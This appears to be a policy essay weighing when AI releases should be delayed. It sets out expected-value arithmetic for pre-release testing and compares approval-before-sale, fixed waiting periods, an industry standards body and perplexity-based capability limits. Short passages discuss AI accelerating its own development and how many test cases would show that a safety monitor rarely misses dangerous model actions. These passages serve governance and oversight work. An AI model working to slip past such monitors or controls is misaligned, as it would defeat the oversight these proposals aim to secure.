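The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the ban it seems to recommend, because nobody can prove that either a technology or its absence is harmless. Keeping a new drug off the market can kill patients it would have saved, and restricting nuclear power can lead to more pollution from coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

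In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay could mean many deaths that AI would have prevented. He still argues in the same essay that companies should slow down, because the measures that reduce AI's risks need time to catch up.

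One reply to Sunstein is to confine the principle to irreversible or catastrophic harm, and Sunstein himself supports a version for catastrophes. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed narrower conditions, under which people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if they can't estimate the probabilities reliably, care little about the gains they would give up, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the other options might bring. A refund agent doesn't meet the last condition. Advanced AI may meet the first and last, but anyone who expects it to cure most diseases will deny that it meets the second.

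Even the narrower principle can't be used to choose if both choices could end in catastrophe. Amodei worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if more careful developers didn't build it. People who consider that as bad as an accident have to compare how likely each outcome is and estimate how much they would learn by waiting.

### What a test is worth

Suppose that releasing a system now does 100 units of good if it is reliable and 500 units of harm if it isn't, and that there is a 5 percent chance that it isn't. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70.

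Testing first delays the release, which reduces the benefit from 100 to 90. A perfect test would stop every unreliable system, so testing would be worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. A test that catches only 40 percent of unreliable systems would let one through in 3 percent of cases, so it would be worth 85.5 − 0.03 × 500 = 70.5, barely more than no test.

More generally, let q be the chance that the system is unreliable, H the harm if it is, c the share of unreliable systems that the test catches, and D the cost of the delay. Testing first is better when

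c × q × H > (1 − q) × D.

The left side is the expected harm that the test prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit lost to delay. With the figures above, the test has to catch at least 38 percent of unreliable systems and pass nearly all reliable ones. If the test that catches 40 percent wrongly rejected one reliable system in 100, it would lose another 0.9, and testing would be worth less than releasing now.

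Whether waiting is worthwhile can therefore depend on the number of trials. Suppose an unreliable system fails on one request in 1,000. A test of 300 requests would catch about 26 percent of such systems, so testing first would be worth only 67. A test of 3,000 requests would catch 95 percent, which would raise the value to about 84 if the delay cost the same.

The size of the harm changes the answer too:

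| Harm if unreliable | Release now | Test that catches 40% | Perfect test | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.5 | 84 | 85.5 | 0 |
| 500 | 70 | 70.5 | 85.5 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −155 | −64.5 | 85.5 | 0 |

If the harm is 50, even a perfect test isn't worth the delay. If it is 5,000, the weak test is better than none, but never releasing the system is better still. At that level of harm, a test would have to catch about two-thirds of unreliable systems to justify release.

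Reversibility has a similar effect. If the operator could withdraw a bad system in time to prevent 80 percent of the 500 in harm, 100 would remain. Releasing now would then be worth 90, which is more than a perfect test would be. A company that pays for only a fifth of the harm also values releasing now at 90, even when nothing can be undone, so it may release when the public would be better off if it waited.

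A company that delays releasing a model can still release it later, but it can't undo some kinds of release. If it publishes the model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so it has more reason to wait than if the model runs only on its own computers. But delay can also do irreversible harm, since a cure that AI helps find later won't help a patient who has already died.

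All of this depends on the 5 percent chance that the system is unreliable, which nobody can measure well. With a harm of 500, a perfect test is worth the delay if that chance is above about 2 percent. A developer might put it at 1 percent and a critic at 10 percent. To show from experience that it is below 2 percent, the developer would need about 150 comparable releases, none of them unreliable. No AI company has such a record, and critics don't have enough cases to prove their figure either, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will usually lose.

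### Approval before sale

Governments and companies are considering four main ways to set that burden.

| Policy | What the developer must provide | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Evidence that the product is safe and effective enough for a stated use | A government agency |
| Fixed testing period | A record of when the testing period began | An auditor |
| Standards body | A model for outsiders to test | An industry body |
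| Capability limits | Evidence that safeguards are adequate for the next level | Not yet decided |

Medicines are the usual model for the first. In the United States, a company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence that a drug works and is safe enough for its intended use. The agency doesn't demand proof that the drug is harmless. A trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a reaction that affects one in 10,000, and the agency accepts worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill.

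The refund agent would fit this system fairly well, since an agency could approve one version for one use with a stated limit on failures. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the agency would have to approve its uses one at a time, as Konrad and colleagues recommend, or approve the whole model without knowing what most people would do with it. A review could also take longer than the time between releases. The FDA aims to complete a standard review in about ten months, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

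Approval before sale also doesn't cover what a company does with a model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying releases unless development and internal use slow down as well. As recent examples of delays, it cites Anthropic, which held back Claude Mythos for more than four months, and the US government, which used export controls to delay Claude Fable. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly argues that internal use can carry unacceptable risks and that thieves could steal a model even if nobody is using it. If only sales have to wait, the company's researchers can use the model to build a stronger one while the public and most outside critics have no access to either.

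A rule about sales can cover foreign products too, so foreign developers gain no advantage in that market. This weakens the objection from international competition, but foreign developers could still get ahead elsewhere, and an agency would struggle to stop people from downloading a foreign open-weight model.

### A fixed wait before internal use

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that applies much earlier. As a developer trains a model, it saves versions called checkpoints. Before using one for anything except safety testing, it would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights, and then wait a fixed number of days. A legislature would set the period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90.

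The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. Training could continue during the wait. annawang thinks that blocking training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and would let improved methods accumulate and produce a larger jump in capability later.

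Ten days is more than enough to run and grade 3 million short refund conversations if a program can do the grading. If experts need an hour to grade each answer, 50 of them could check 3,000 answers in seven and a half working days, but 3 million would take them 7,500 days. A problem that appears only after a month of continuous work might not show up in ten days. annawang suggests lengthening the wait over time, partly because more capable models may have such problems.

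Outside testers already get more than ten days in some cases. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, apparently the longest documented period among recent models. The European Union's code of practice calls for at least 20 working days for most systemic risks.

A calendar rule guarantees time for testing, but it doesn't require the model to pass. The auditor can confirm when the wait began without judging whether the tests were any good. annawang mentions an alternative in which the wait lasts until the developer meets some condition. Someone would then have to define that condition and check it.

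*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a waiting period for a different reason. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, so that AI can't speed up its own development out of control. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed some training.

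Gould and Bostock estimated the effect of waiting using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate for such a dangerous race.

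That is a fair criticism of the wait as a way to slow research. But on the same figures, the wait looks better as a period for testing, because each new model would get 60 days of tests while research continued at almost the same speed. With so little delay, even a fairly weak test can be worth doing.

International competition is a stronger objection to this policy because the policy slows research directly. If a country led its rival by eight months, a 126-day delay would use up about half of that lead unless the rival slowed down too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, Lifland would have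 the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test frontier models. FINRA is a private organization, supervised by a government agency, that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht.

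An AI standards body could update its tests faster than a legislature could change a law, and compare models from different companies on the same tests. But the companies that know most about testing would also be the ones it had to judge. FINRA has power over brokers because most of them can't do business with the public unless they join. An AI standards body would need a similar requirement, or a company that failed a test could leave.

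Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards and a way to report failed checks to people outside the company. Otherwise it could become a "checkbox exercise". Even a good testing body would face the limits described earlier, so a pass should come with a failure rate, a confidence level and a stated use.

Chinese companies may not want to join a body led by the United States. Elon Musk has suggested that leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. That would reduce the fear that only one country was holding its models back, but each company would have to let its rivals examine an unreleased product.

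### Limits on capability

The fourth policy would hold back capability until safeguards catch up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

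They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4. A more capable model usually has a lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a certain score until their safeguards were ready. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from METR that perplexity is much better for this purpose than computing power, because much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

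In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own results and offered to work on shared measures, but had reservations about a limit based on perplexity. The score covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. With a limit on perplexity alone, a company could still make its models more capable through more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers the score an excellent research tool, but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

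Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index of capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does. Companies under a limit would also have more reason to improve the later stages of training, so the slowdown might well be smaller.

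Measuring whether the safeguards are adequate is harder still. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a question of reliability, because a monitor is adequate only if it misses few enough dangerous actions. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100, testers would need it to catch all of about 300 realistic examples. Such examples are scarce if the model rarely does anything dangerous.

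Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and say OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They also acknowledge that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. If China joined, inspectors would have to run each country's unreleased models on agreed texts to check their perplexity, and the results would show each government how far ahead or behind it was. Pachocki hesitated before publishing OpenAI's scores because they would similarly give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.
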